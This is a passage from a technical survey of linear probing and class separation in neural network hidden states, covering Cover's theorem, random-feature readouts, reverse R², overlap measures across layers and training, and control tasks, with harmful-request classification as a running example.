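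With few training examples, many boundaries separate the classes perfectly, so a probe's classification of a new request depends on which boundary the fitting method selects, such as the one with the smallest weights. Real probes still often do well on held-out data because real classes cluster and the usual methods place the boundary between the clusters. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964), an earlier report on the same results, includes neither effect in its calculation.

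Hidden states are not always in general position. At the word "kill" in the running example, two requests share one hidden state, so no probe can separate them. Hidden states may also lie in a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than they have coordinates. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) explains that Cover's theorem then applies with the smaller dimension.

Researchers can reduce the dimension before fitting a probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compresses hidden states of 2,048 numbers to their 16 leading principal components, the directions in which the training data vary most. In 16 dimensions, a hyperplane could separate the two classes in only about one in 10²²⁶ random labellings of 864 points, so perfect training accuracy would be evidence of a difference between the classes. However, the probe misses any difference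 outside those 16 directions.

### Linear readout from random features

Cover's count also applies to curved boundaries, such as spheres, if we treat them as flat boundaries in a space with extra coordinates. For example, if a square has corners at (±1, ±1), the product of the two coordinates is +1 at both ends of one diagonal and −1 at both ends of the other. With this product as a third coordinate, a flat cut can produce the two labellings that no straight line could produce in the plane.

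The layers of a neural network also compute new coordinates, and a probe can succeed on them even if the network has learned nothing. In October 2026, Kutluozen and colleagues examined this for random feature maps, which are fixed functions, such as untrained networks, that use untrained weights to turn an input into many numbers. If such a map is wide enough, a linear probe can recover almost any sufficiently smooth property of the input from the map's output.

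Their formal version concerns k factors, such as the positions of objects in a picture. With probability at least 1 − δ, a linear readout with a mean squared error of at most ε exists once the number of random features reaches

k K² R² / (ε δ)

where K limits the size of each feature and R measures how complicated the factors are as functions of the input. The proof writes each factor as a weighted average over infinitely many possible random features. An average over a random sample of features approximates it, and the squared error shrinks in proportion to the sample size, so halving the permitted error doubles the number of features needed.

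Testing on held-out data shows whether a probe has merely memorised its labels, but it can't rule out this kind of success. The theorem's error is an average over all inputs of the relevant kind, so the readout also works on inputs not used for fitting. To find out whether training made a property readable, researchers compare the network with an untrained one.

The theorem doesn't make every probe result trivial, because R may be enormous for a property like the harmfulness of a request, and a real network may be far too narrow for the guarantee to apply.

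### Linear world models and three diagnostics

Kutluozen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of representation that allow an accurate probe. In a linear world model, the factors account for most of the variation in the hidden states. Formally, the hidden state for an input x is

f(x) = W z(x) + μ + ε(x)

where z(x) contains the factors, rescaled to have variance 1 and no correlation with each other, W is a fixed matrix and μ a constant. The remainder ε(x) is uncorrelated with the factors, and its variance is at most a small multiple σ² of the variance that the factors contribute. In the other kind, which they call a kernel machine, the factors are still linearly readable but make up a small part of a representation that varies mostly in other ways.

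For example, a hidden state might have 100 coordinates, each with variance 1, of which two are factors and the other 98 are unrelated to them. A probe can read both factors perfectly by ignoring the other coordinates, even though the factors account for only 2% of the variance.

Three diagnostics help tell the two kinds apart:

- Reverse predictivity runs the probe backwards. Instead of predicting the factors from the hidden state, it predicts the hidden state from the factors and reports the share of the total variance explained, called reverse R². In the example above it is 0.02, while the ordinary, forward R² is 1.
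- Spectral concentration measures whether the factors occupy the leading principal components. With r independent factors, it takes the first r components, rescales each to variance 1 and averages the share of each that is a linear function of the factors.
- Transfer to new conditions means fitting a probe on one kind of input, such as pictures in one style, and testing it on another.

A linear world model scores high on all three measures, but high scores don't prove that a network has one. A network with low scores could still encode a factor faithfully along a curve.

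Kutluozen and colleagues tested the diagnostics on a simulation with two known factors. They passed the factors through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a small network, which they either left untrained or trained to report the factors. Some of the training runs used weight decay, a penalty on large weights. At a width of 1,024, the results were:

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration |
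|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 | close to 1 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 | close to 1 |
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 | 0.71 |

Reverse R² clearly separates these three networks, which a forward probe can't distinguish. Weight decay probably has its effect because reading a factor from a direction with little variance requires large readout weights, so penalising those weights pushes the factors into directions with more variance. Spectral concentration worked less well in very wide networks because the untrained network's score rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at 1,024.

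There is also a theoretical reason to test transfer. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) studied probes trained on only some combinations of concepts. They assumed that the probes classify every combination correctly and assign the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on. For two-valued concepts and probes trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss, they proved that the representation must then be a sum of one vector per concept, and that changes in different concepts must shift it in directions at right angles to each other.

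For requests to a chat model, this would mean that changing the content from harmless to harmful shifts the hidden state by the same vector whether the wording sounds risky or plain. The requirement of identical probabilities is very strict, and they call it an idealisation. In the image models they tested, the representations only partly had this structure, but those with more of it did better on unseen combinations.

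### Results on pretrained vision models

To apply the diagnostics to real networks, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 20,000 scenes with people and animals at known positions, half in an underwater style and half in a western style. They fitted probes for 12 position factors on DINOv3-B/16, an image model with 768 numbers per hidden state. Forward R² was 0.88, against 0.66 for probes fitted with a well-chosen penalty on an untrained copy. The untrained copy reached three quarters of a score that many researchers would take as evidence of learning, but the gap shows that 768 random features are too few to guarantee accurate forward decoding.

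Reverse R² was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the untrained one. The 0.18 is better than it looks, because 12 factors can't linearly explain more variance than the 12 leading principal components contain. For the underwater scenes, this ceiling was 0.61. The trained model reached 35% of it and the untrained model 5%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes, trained models reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling and untrained ones 7% to 11%.

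The evidence from transfer is weaker. When the probes were tested on the other style, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. Kutluozen and colleagues stress that the gap between the models remained. However, even after they rescaled the trained model's predictions for the new style, R² was only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

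Raw reverse R² can also be misleading. On dSprites and MPI3D, two standard sets of simple images, the trained model had a higher forward R² than the untrained network but a lower reverse R². The untrained network's hidden states varied in only a few directions on these images, so a few factors could explain much of the variance. Reverse R² therefore needs to be reported with its ceiling.

The positions could be decoded more accurately from larger DINOv3 models, but they accounted for less of the variance in those models' representations. From the smallest model to the largest, forward R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169. A low reverse R² is not in itself a defect, because a general-purpose network has to represent many other things. The same should hold for a language model and a single label such as "harmful", though Kutluozen and colleagues tested only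 image models. The directions that an accurate harmfulness probe ignores could still affect how the model treats unfamiliar requests.

### What a linear map can't change

A network's layers alternate between affine maps, which multiply the hidden state by a matrix and add a constant, and nonlinear functions. To study what each step contributes, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, introduced a measure that counts intruders. It considers every flat cut that keeps all points of a target class A on one side, and finds the smallest number m of points from the other class B that end up on that side too. The measure is

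s(A, B) = 1 − m / |A|

where |A| is the number of target points. It is 1 exactly when a hyperplane can separate the classes.

For example, five harmful requests might score 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and five harmless ones 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5. A cut that keeps every harmful request must be below 3, so it also includes the harmless requests at 4 and 5, and s = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. If the harmless requests are the target, the cut must be above 5 and includes only the harmful request at 3, so s = 0.8. The best ordinary classifier puts the cut between 5 and 6 and has an accuracy of 90%. The first value of s is useful to an operator who must catch every harmful request and wants to know how many false alarms will result, but a single unusual harmful request can lower it sharply.

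Wei and colleagues proved that s stays the same under any injective affine map, meaning one that never sends two different hidden states to the same point. Let the map be T(h) = Mh + c, and take any cut with score w·h + b. Because the map is injective, there is a vector v with Mᵀv = w. The cut with weights v and constant b − v·c then gives T(h) the score

v·(Mh + c) + b − v·c = w·h + b

so every point keeps its score and stays on the same side. In the same way, any useful cut after the map has a counterpart before it.

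The best possible linear probe therefore does equally well before and after such a map, even if the map changes every distance and angle. Silhouette scores and difference-of-means probes can improve without any gain in linear separability. A penalised probe can improve too, because stretching the data changes how large the probe's weights have to be.

Any gain in linear separability must come from the nonlinearity. Suppose harmful requests have the values −2 and 2 in one coordinate x and harmless ones have the value 0. No single threshold on x separates the two classes. An affine map to the pair (x, −x) keeps the points on a line in the same order, so they are still not linearly separable. ReLU, a common nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero, then moves the harmful requests to (0, 2) and (2, 0) and leaves the harmless ones at (0, 0). The coordinates now sum to 2 for every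 harmful request and 0 for every harmless one, so a straight line separates them.

Wei and colleagues generalised this trick and proved how much separation it must add under certain conditions. In constructed datasets with 40 points per class and 16 intruders, s stayed at 0.6 after the affine map and rose to 1 after the nonlinearity. Without such conditions, a nonlinearity can also destroy separation.

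They then examined a small image model trained to recognise 200 classes, and counted how many classes their search could separate from all the others. In the first block of the fully trained network, the count was 7 before the nonlinearity and 177 after it. From the third block on, it was 177 both before and after. The search can miss a separating cut, so these counts are minimums, and part of the rise may come from cuts becoming easier to find. The untrained network's count also rose in the first block, from 0 to about 65, so some of the gain needs no learning, as the theory of random features suggests.

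In a language model, the theorem applies only to computations on a single hidden state. A layer can also make classes easier to separate at one position by adding information from earlier positions.

### When the class means coincide

In the example with harmful requests at −2 and 2 and harmless ones at 0, both classes have a mean of 0. Logistic regression finds no direction in this data, or in any data where the two classes have the same mean μ.

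When both classes have the same mean hidden state μ, a probe with weights w and constant b has the same average score, m = w·μ + b, in each class. The logistic loss is a convex function of the score (its graph curves upwards), so the average loss over scattered scores is at least as large as the loss at their average. Setting w to zero and b to m gives every request the score m, which can't increase the average loss in either class. The best probe therefore gives every request the same score, regardless of its hidden state. An L2 penalty strengthens this result because it is smallest when the weights are zero.

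In the example, a probe with zero weights has a loss of 0.69. With w = 1 and b = 0, the loss on the harmful request at 2 falls to 0.13, but the loss on the harmful request at −2 rises to 2.13. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the average loss rises to 0.91.

The difference-of-means and Fisher directions are also zero when the means coincide. No hyperplane can separate the classes perfectly either, because one class would have only positive scores and the other only negative ones, so their average scores would differ. A hand-picked hyperplane can still beat chance. Labelling a request harmful when x is above 1 flags half of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, which gives 75% accuracy when the classes are of equal size.

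The result concerns the true means of the classes. Even when these are equal, the means of a limited training sample nearly always differ slightly, so a probe with thousands of coordinates will still find a direction and may fit the training labels perfectly, but its accuracy falls to about chance on held-out data. Some methods for erasing a class from hidden states use this result by making the class means equal.

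Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, applied the idea to how language models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. They trained probes to predict a number's remainder after division by T, which for T = 10 is its last digit. Earlier researchers had found strong repeating patterns in number representations, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and some had concluded that the models had learned the corresponding remainders.

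Fu and colleagues proved that the strength of the pattern with period T is proportional to the variance among the class means. If the pattern is absent, the class means are equal and a fitted probe can't do better than chance. They state this for all linear probes, but the hand-picked cut is a counterexample.

However, a strong pattern doesn't guarantee that a probe will succeed. In a special case of their counterexample, each number from 0 to 999 is represented by its own value on the number line. Numbers ending in 0 have a mean of 495 and numbers ending in 9 a mean of 504, but the standard deviation within each class is about 289, and the last digits repeat every ten numbers. A linear probe for ten classes can divide the line into at most ten intervals, so its accuracy can't exceed 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing.

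Something similar happened in a trained network. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and an LSTM, an older design, on the same text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, probes for a number's last digit scored 85 on the transformer and near 0 on the LSTM, although the LSTM had the stronger pattern. The LSTM's class means differed, but mostly in directions where numbers with the same last digit also varied widely. When they added residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, the LSTM's score rose to 39.

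## Measurements of class separation across layers and during training

In trained image classifiers, linear probes usually separate the classes better in deeper layers. Alain and Bengio found this pattern when they fitted probes throughout two networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Later researchers have confirmed it in many networks, but they have also found layers where the improvement stops and measures of separation that do not show it.

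### Probe accuracy from layer to layer

In ResNet-50, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of validation images. The error fell to 94% after the first block of layers and to 31% after the sixteenth and last, rising only once, from 76% to 77%. Inception v3, another image classifier, showed the same steady improvement across its layers after two weeks of training.

A layer can't add information about the image, because it computes its output from the previous layer's output alone. Alain and Bengio argue that the layers make existing information easier to use. They compare a picture of a lion with a printout of an image file as a string of digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but nobody could spot a lion in them. The training loss penalises mistakes by the output layer, which is a linear classifier, so training pushes the last hidden layer towards linear separability.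 The loss doesn't require this of earlier layers, and Alain and Bengio regard the separability there as a by-product.

Some of the improvement has other causes. The ResNet-50 probes used the average of each feature over all positions in the image. They received 256 numbers per image in the first blocks and 2,048 in the last, so the later probes had more information to use. Untrained layers can also reduce probe error, as the theory of random features predicts. In a small untrained network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU.

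The improvement can also level off early. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) reports that in two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, probes came close to the final accuracy after about five of 12 layers and eight of 19. The remaining layers mostly compressed the hidden states and discarded features that don't help to tell the classes apart. The *spring block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* relates how much each layer contributes to class separation to the noise in training and the strength of the nonlinearity. Depending on these two factors, all layers contribute about equally, or the deep or shallow ones contribute more.

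Alain and Bengio's explanation applies only to the classes that a network learns to output. A language model's output layer predicts words, so its last hidden layers do not have to keep other classes apart. In some chat models, class separation falls again in the deeper layers.

Training also affects early and late layers differently. In *The Confusion is Real* (2026), probes fitted to the later layers of an image model kept improving throughout training, while those fitted to early layers improved at first, then slowly got worse. The last hidden layer is almost guaranteed to improve. Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (2023) that, in a network with one hidden layer whose output weights are always the best possible, training accuracy rises exactly when the hidden layer becomes more linearly separable.

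Comparisons between checkpoints also need an estimate of noise. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, measured the responses of single neurons, without probes, in a language model for code at checkpoints spanning two trillion tokens of training. Wilam measured each concept with two separately drawn sets of prompts and used the distance between these measurements as the unit of noise. If neighbouring checkpoints differ by less than this distance, a change can't be dated to the interval between them.

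Perfect separation of the training examples is so common that it provides little information about a layer. *RAPTOR* (2026) found a separating hyperplane in 152 of 168 combinations of text dataset and layer.

### Manifold capacity, neural collapse and the generalized discrimination value

Manifold capacity extends Cover's count from single points to whole class clouds, which this literature calls manifolds. Suppose we label the clouds at random, so that all points in a cloud share a label. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) defines the capacity as

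α = P / N

where N is the number of dimensions and P the critical number of clouds, up to which a hyperplane can separate most of the labellings. For single points, α is about 2 by Cover's result. It falls as the clouds become wider, extend in more dimensions or have more strongly correlated centres. Different combinations of these properties can produce the same capacity, as *Neural population geometry* (2021) points out, so the capacity alone doesn't reveal how wide the clouds are.

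Neural collapse is the limit a classifier approaches when training continues long after it classifies every training example correctly. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) documents it in the last hidden layer, where the points of each class converge towards their mean, and the class means become equally distant from their common centre and separated by equal angles. With C classes, the cosine between any two means, measured from that centre, approaches −1/(C−1), which is −1 for two classes and −0.11 for ten. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists conditions for neural collapse, including that identical or very similar inputs belong to the same class. Next-word prediction violates this condition because the same words can have many continuations.

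The generalized discrimination value (GDV), which *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) introduced, compares distances. After standardising each of the D coordinates and halving it, researchers compute

GDV = (average distance within classes − average distance between classes) / √D

A GDV of 0 means complete overlap, and −1 means very strong separation. Like the silhouette score, the GDV uses every coordinate. In the earlier example with 1,000 coordinates, where a probe on a single coordinate is 99.9% accurate, the GDV is only −0.0006. For two classes of equal size in many dimensions, a GDV near 0 is roughly −0.7 times the share of the variance that lies between the classes. The GDV is therefore more like reverse R² than a probe's accuracy.

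### The overlap of thickened clouds

These measures don't include a test of whether a change from one layer or epoch (one pass through the training data) to the next exceeds chance. Majhi (2026), in *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, added such tests to a direct measure of overlap and applied the measure 52,650 times across 111 networks.

For each of the two classes, the method places a ball of radius r around every hidden state and merges the balls into one region. The overlap at that radius is the space the two regions share. It is empty until r reaches half the distance between the two closest points of different classes. As r grows further, patches of overlap appear and merge.

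*The Intersection Euler Characteristic Profile* (Kawamura, Majhi and Mitra, 2026) describes the overlap at each radius r by its Euler characteristic, which in a plane is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes. Thoroughly mixed clouds meet in many small patches, so the number is large. Plotting it against r gives a curve. The overlap mass is the total area between this curve and the horizontal axis, with area below the axis also counted as positive.

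Majhi then shuffles the class labels among the points, usually 199 times, and computes the mass for each shuffle. If the true labels give a smaller mass than every shuffle, the p-value is 1/200, or 0.005. The interaction quotient is the true mass divided by the average shuffled mass. It is about 1 if the classes are as mixed as randomly labelled points and approaches 0 as they separate. Pairs that passed the test had quotients from 0.05 to 0.9, so a significant result doesn't mean the clouds are disjoint.

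The Euler characteristic is zero when there is no overlap, but also when the overlap is ring-shaped, because the ring's one piece and one hole cancel out. Majhi therefore checked whether the curve stayed at zero after the clouds had met, and it never did in the 52,650 measurements.

The method requires a great deal of computation in high dimensions, so Majhi first compressed the hidden states to a few principal components, usually five. This compression can bring points of different classes closer together but never move them further apart, so some of the measured overlap may not exist in the full space. An earlier measure, from *Mixup Barcodes* (Wagner, Arustamyan and Wheeler, 2024), handles only two classes at a time, has no significance test and took on average 8.5 times as long on the same data.

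Overlap in this sense differs from linear separability. A flat cut can separate the two stacked sheets of paper, although even small balls overlap across the gap. Small balls don't overlap when the marble is inside a much larger hollow ball, but no flat cut can separate the two objects. Pulling the sheets further apart would reduce their overlap without changing their linear separability.

### Which classes overlap, and in which layers

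Majhi first tested, on MNIST digits, whether classifiers confuse the classes that overlap more. Over the 45 pairs of digits, the rank correlation between the quotient and a linear classifier's confusions was 0.83. The digits 4 and 9 overlapped most, with a quotient of 0.61, and the digits 0 and 1 overlapped least, with a quotient of 0.05.

This result comes from raw pixels, not from any network's hidden states, although the paper's abstract reports it alongside its findings on networks. The measure also had no advantage here. Counting how many of a point's five nearest neighbours belong to the other class gave a correlation of 0.86, and the error of a linear probe gave 0.83.

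In trained networks, most of the separation occurred in the last layers. In a 56-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the average quotient was 0.72 near the input, 0.63 and 0.57 in the next two stages, and 0.18 in the last. The quotient was 0.74 for both the raw images and the last layer of an untrained network, so the classes already differ somewhat in the pixels, and an untrained network leaves that difference almost unchanged.

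A network's last layers can strongly separate classes that have no meaning. Majhi gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and trained a network until it had memorised them. On the training images, the quotient for these labels stayed near 1 in the first three stages and fell to 0.26 in the last, where all 45 pairs of classes were significantly separated. The network's accuracy on test images was at chance.

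In a vision transformer trained from scratch, by contrast, the quotient fell to 0.31 in the sixth block and then rose to 0.39 before the output, while the nearest-neighbour count and the Fisher ratio continued to improve. A pretrained vision transformer showed no such rise, and Majhi attributes the difference to the amount of training data.

Majhi also measured groups of three classes, which pairwise methods can't do. In 97% of cases, a group's quotient was no higher than that of its most overlapping pair. Randomly labelled points meet that criterion 83% of the time, so the 97% is less impressive than it seems, but the group quotients were also much lower relative to the pairs than in random data. The groups added nothing to the pairs for predicting which classes a network confuses.

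BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, gave similar results for groups of three but very different amounts of separation. On posts from ten newsgroups, the average quotient in the last layer was 0.46 for BERT and 0.73 for GPT-2. On Wikipedia abstracts in ten categories, it was 0.16 for BERT and 0.46 for GPT-2.

Averages over classes can hide differences between them. *Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks* (2022) found two groups of classes with markedly different distributions of hidden states, but only in the deeper layers. The difference correlated with how far the networks had memorised training examples and how well they resisted adversarial inputs.

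### How 5,633 significant changes misled

To find out when classes separate, Majhi saved five 20-layer networks at 12 points during training. For each pair of classes and each stage, Majhi compared the overlap mass at neighbouring checkpoints on eight separate groups of images, then tested whether the eight differences were more consistent than they would be if their signs were random. Of the 12,375 tests, 5,633 were significant.

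The raw mass has units of distance, because it is the area under a curve plotted against the radius of the balls. Doubling every coordinate therefore doubles the mass, even though the arrangement of the points stays the same. During the first epoch, the hidden states in the deepest stage spread out so much that the average mass for shuffled labels grew twentyfold. As a result, all 1,125 significant changes in that epoch were increases in raw mass, although the classes were separating relative to chance.

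The same error occurred late in training, but in the other direction. Near the input, all 225 tests between epochs 50 and 60 were significant, even though the quotient there was flat. Weight decay was shrinking the hidden states, which also reduced the mass.

Dividing the mass by the largest radius considered, which grows and shrinks with the hidden states, removes the units. By the end of training, the average ratio had dropped from 0.78 to 0.16 in the last stage, but only from 0.76 to 0.73 near the input. In the corrected test, 2,707 changes were significant, and 2,026 of them were decreases in overlap. Nearly two thirds of the 2,707 fell within the first eight epochs. Under a stricter correction for the number of tests, only 254 remained, all in the first epoch, so the evidence for early separation is much stronger than the evidence for later changes.

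A measure without units can still change when the class overlap doesn't. The nearest-neighbour count gave nearly the same timing as the corrected mass, but the Fisher ratio rose or fell at almost every step because it responds to any drift of the class means.

The same caution applies to comparisons between layers. *CLUE* (2025) measures the distance between the mean vectors of successful and failed attempts by language models across layers. That distance would also grow if the vectors became longer. The paper's two-dimensional plots are better evidence of separation. They show the classes overlapping in shallow layers and forming distinct clusters in the last layer.

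### Augmentation, weight decay and test accuracy

Majhi also trained 96 residual networks on CIFAR-10 that differed in depth, width, weight decay and augmentation, which here means randomly cropping and flipping the training images. Matched networks that differed in only one of these show what each choice does to the last stage:

| Change | Test accuracy | Tests in which overlap mass fell | Class pairs whose quotient changed significantly |
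|---|---|---|---|
| Adding augmentation | +5.5 points | 1,307 of 2,160 | 44 of 45 fell |
| Adding weight decay | +3.3 points | 1,743 of 2,160 | 2 fell, 32 rose |
| Doubling the width | +1.4 points | 297 of 2,160 | 1 fell |
| 56 layers instead of 20 | none | 39 of 1,080 | 11 rose |

Augmentation separated the classes, lowering the average quotient from 0.230 to 0.171. Weight decay simplified the whole arrangement of points, so the overlap for shuffled labels shrank at least as much as the overlap for the true ones. This left the classes slightly more mixed relative to chance. Accuracy still rose, so a network can become more accurate without its classes separating further in this sense.

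The two versions of the measure also differed greatly in how well they predicted test accuracy across the 96 networks. Features based on the raw mass and the radius of first contact reached an R² of 0.94, compared with 0.34 for features based on the quotient. Majhi argues that the raw features are predictive because they retain the scale of the hidden states, which the quotient removes. The design of the experiment probably matters too. Augmentation and weight decay produced the largest gains in accuracy and the largest drops in mass, so a regression could predict accuracy well just by distinguishing networks trained in different ways. Its predictions might be much worse for networks that all share one training recipe.

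Neither version improved on simpler measures. A set of these measures, dominated by linear-probe accuracy, reached 0.987, and adding the overlap features gave scores between 0.985 and 0.988. This is unsurprising because a linear probe on the last hidden layer is almost equivalent to the output layer.

Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation* that too much separation between classes can lead to overfitting, because features that generalise well require some entanglement.

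### A training penalty that increased overlap

If overlap can be measured, it might seem natural to train networks to reduce it. The Euler characteristic changes in whole-number jumps, so it provides no gradient for training. Majhi replaced it with a smooth penalty, averaged over pairs of images x and y from different classes:

exp(−‖f(x) − f(y)‖² / (2sσ²))

Here f(x) is the hidden state for image x, σ² is the median squared distance between images of the same class, and s takes several values to cover different scales. The penalty is large when images of different classes lie close together relative to images of the same class. λ sets the penalty's weight in the training loss.

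In one version, the optimiser treated σ² as a constant when computing each update. If σ² had been constant, enlarging all the hidden states would have reduced the penalty by increasing the distances between classes. But σ² grew in proportion, so the enlargement did not reduce the penalty. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the quotient increased from 0.159 to 0.344 and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 86.5%.

Letting the optimiser account for changes in σ² closed this loophole, but the results were worse. At λ = 2 the quotient reached 0.488, compared with 0.167 without the penalty, and accuracy dropped from 92.1% to 65.7%. At λ = 8 training failed altogether.

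Majhi attributes the second failure to the networks lowering the penalty by spreading out each class, but that doesn't fit the formula, because a larger σ² makes the penalty larger. Using the median may have left another way to lower the penalty without reducing overlap. If most pairs within a class are close together, σ² is small no matter how widely the remaining points scatter. In both versions, the penalty went down and the measured overlap went up. The two networks at each setting gave similar results except where training failed.

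### Probes and density clusters in ResNet152

A probe can also separate classes long before they form distinct clusters. If points evenly fill a square, with one class in the left half and another in the right, a linear probe is perfectly accurate, but an algorithm that looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones finds a single cluster.

In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) compared the two approaches in ResNet152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, on 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes. The clustering algorithm used no labels. Doimo then scored its clusters against the class labels with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 when clusters are unrelated to the classes and 1 when they match exactly.

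Probe accuracy rose almost linearly through the network, but the clustering score stayed near zero for more than 140 layers and then climbed quickly, from 0.02 at layer 145 to 0.12 at layer 148 and 0.4 at layer 151. In most layers, a probe's boundary may therefore pass through a region dense with images, with no gap to separate borderline images from the rest.

Broad categories formed clusters in earlier layers than narrow ones. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) describes two large clusters at layer 142, one mostly of animals and one mostly of artefacts. By layer 148 these had split into many smaller clusters, including separate ones for iPods, piggy banks and beer bottles. Probe accuracy for the broad division into animals and objects had already levelled off around layer 124.

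The choice of measure also affects when separation seems to happen during training. In the output of ResNet152, the share of an image's 30 nearest neighbours that belonged to its own class rose mostly in the first 13 of 90 epochs, while the clustering score rose steadily throughout, to 0.45. Images moved close to others of their class early, but the sparse regions between classes took much longer to form.

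Clusters do not always appear late and suddenly. In a vision transformer, they formed gradually from the middle of the network onwards. In Image GPT, which learns to generate images without labels, the clustering score was close to zero in every layer, although around layer 20 about 35% of an image's nearest neighbours shared its class.

### Accurate probes with weak discrimination values

Kissane, Schilling and Krauss (2025), in *Probing Internal Representations of Multi-Word Verbs in Large Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in BERT. They compared phrasal verbs such as "give up", whose particle can move ("turn the light off"), with prepositional verbs such as "look at", whose particle can't. They trained logistic regression probes and linear support vector machines, which are fitted to separate classes by a wide margin, on the hidden state at the verb. None of the verb–particle combinations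 in the test set appeared in the training set.

Both kinds of probe reached 99% accuracy in the middle layers, but the GDV was never stronger than −0.049. It was strongest in layers 3 and 4, where logistic regression was less accurate than in the input layer. Accuracy and GDV were not significantly correlated across layers for either kind of probe, though with only 13 layers, a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected.

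Both kinds of probe were linear, so 99% accuracy means that a hyperplane separated the two types of verb in nearly all the test examples. This conflicts with Kissane and colleagues' suggestion that the types may not be linearly separable in BERT and that the probes detected a nonlinear distinction. The GDV doesn't measure linear separability. By the approximation above, a GDV of −0.049 means that about 7% of the variance lay between the two types, which is enough for a probe to tell them apart if each type varies little along the direction that separates them.

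The accuracies warrant some caution because the 1,145 test examples contained only nine different verb–particle combinations. In BERT's input layer, a word has nearly the same hidden state in every sentence, so a probe tends to get all examples of a verb right or all of them wrong. Logistic regression scored 87% on this layer, the score it would get by misclassifying every example of "depend on" and getting the other eight combinations right.

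## Controls for what a probe is really reading

Two labelled sets of text nearly always differ in more than their labels. Harmful requests may be longer than harmless ones, contain words such as "bomb" or come from a collection with its own phrasing, and a probe can use any of these differences. In BERT's input layer, Kissane and colleagues' probe could score 87% just by recognising individual words. Testing on held-out requests from the same collections doesn't reveal such shortcuts, so researchers use controls, each of which rules out only some explanations.

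### Random-label control tasks

Mishra and colleagues ran the simplest control, fitting the probe to shuffled labels, and got an average AUROC of 0.488, close to the expected 0.5. A much higher score would point to an error in the procedure. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and any shortcut, so this control can't distinguish a probe that relies entirely on word choice from one that reads the intended class.

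Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a random task that a probe can actually learn. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, so that "dog" might become a preposition.
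2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, in both the training and the test sentences.
3. Train a second probe of the same kind on the random tags.
4. Subtract its test accuracy from the first probe's accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

A probe can learn the random tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag, so low selectivity means that the probe could have reached its score on the real task largely by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra 0.1 points on the real task may therefore reflect a greater capacity to memorise.

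Selectivity can also change a comparison between networks. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, so by accuracy alone, training seemed to have added almost nothing. But selectivity was 31.4 on the ELMo layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, which suggests that the probe on the trained layer relied less on word identity. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

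Later papers criticised the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in a control task. The best model for a control task memorises the vocabulary, so the task may have little in common with the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially when the probes ran on a randomly initialised model. The control score therefore depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily word identity can be read from the hidden states.

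Researchers now design the random labels to test for the specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate successful from failed hidden states taken at different positions in a model's reasoning. Success rates vary by position, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. One control shuffles the labels among the states at each position, which preserves the success rate there. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another.

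### Untrained networks

To find out what training contributed, researchers replace the network's weights with random ones and fit the same kind of probe on the same inputs. A probe can still perform well on this untrained network, as the theory of random features predicts.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe on the hidden states of a randomly initialised BERT distinguished positive from negative sentences better than chance, using 300 sentences from film reviews. The title refers to a similar result from a 2009 brain-scanning experiment. Researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people, and a standard analysis that didn't correct for multiple comparisons found responses in its brain.

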